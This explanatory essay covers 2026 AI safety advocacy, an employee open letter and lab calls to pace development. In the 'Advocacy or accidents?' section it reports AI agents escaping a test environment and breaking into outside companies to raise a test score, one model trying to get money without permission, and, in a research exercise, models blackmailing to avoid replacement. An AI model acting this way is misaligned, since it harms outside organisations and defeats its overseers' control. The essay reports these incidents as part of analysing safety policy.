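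According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company.

These signatures carry more weight than those of 2015 because the signatories work for the companies that would have to slow down. They asked for the ability to slow down but left open whether anyone should use it. Their request is very similar to MIRI's call for an off switch.

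MIRI and FLI had a practical reason to address the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that everyone slows down, but if it slows down alone, its rivals get ahead and the danger remains. An outside authority that can check all of them would remove the fear of being overtaken.

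In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned in a post that AI could end humanity. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received his shares, so he no longer stood to gain from the company's value. His post had more than 115 million views by then. A few days later Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

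Others in the industry were unmoved. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw "zero chance" of AI ending humanity. Soares, by contrast, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 per cent in an interview, Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reported in October. The article gave Hinton's estimate as about 10 per cent.

### Advocacy or accidents?

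Incidents involving AI systems had strengthened the case considerably. On 21 July 2026, a week before the employees' statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations since April. One of the models had tried to get access to money without permission.

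Altman's account suggests that the accidents changed his position. He called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. According to Axios, it was only after this that he said the world might have to pace AI development. He had heard MIRI's arguments for more than a decade without reaching that conclusion.

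Progress in AI is another explanation. Near the start of their statement, the employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. People who expected their own work to speed up had a reason to want a way to slow down, regardless of the break-in. Anthropic had supported the option of a pause in June, before OpenAI's disclosure, so the July incident cannot explain everything.

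Advocacy still played a smaller but real part. In 2024 Bourgon wrote that, even if officials were not yet persuaded, campaigners could prepare policies for use after a serious but survivable AI disaster. When the break-ins happened, people already had words to describe them and a proposal to support. Without the earlier warnings, people might have treated the break-ins as ordinary computer security failures. However, the engineers who had to contain the agents might have worked out the need for brakes themselves.

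The timing makes it hard to credit MIRI or FLI with the change. Both had been asking for a halt or a pause since early 2023, but the companies acted in the summer when their own systems escaped. Even MIRI now lists the accidents, along with Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown, among the reasons a global conversation has begun.

Researchers can also produce alarming evidence without waiting for an accident. Anthropic ran an exercise in which AI models in a fictional company resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. A member of its alignment team said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", as quoted by Willison (2026). This was technical research done to support advocacy, much as MIRI's dissenter had recommended, and it needed the kind of access to advanced models that a company has.

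### The case for the laboratories

Some people now think research inside the companies offers more than MIRI's campaign. Staff there can test a safety method on the most capable models and start using it within weeks, whereas rival governments would have to negotiate and agree on a treaty. OpenAI stopped its own training soon after the July break-in, faster than any legislature could have acted.

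Automation could strengthen this argument. MIRI's case depends on alignment research being too slow, but if AI systems can do most of that research, ten years might be enough for work that would have taken people several generations. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If even part of that ability carries over to alignment, the 2023 forecast could be badly out of date.

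The figure covers AI research in general, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. An independent test had more modest results. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Good engineering that leads to a wrong or unhelpful conclusion is a particular danger in alignment, where MIRI's mathematicians had already found it hard to tell useful results from merely correct ones.

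Soares compares the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans are useful, but they do not make the potion of immortality work. He told Exame that current systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that nobody will get a second attempt once they could succeed. If so, methods that pass every test on today's models may still fail on the first system able to destroy humanity. The companies' defenders have to show that lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and so far they have had no way to do that directly.

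Automated research would also make AI more capable, perhaps faster than it made AI safe. That worried many of the people best placed to benefit from it, including OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic, which does as much as any company to automate research, wanted the option of a pause partly so that alignment work could catch up.
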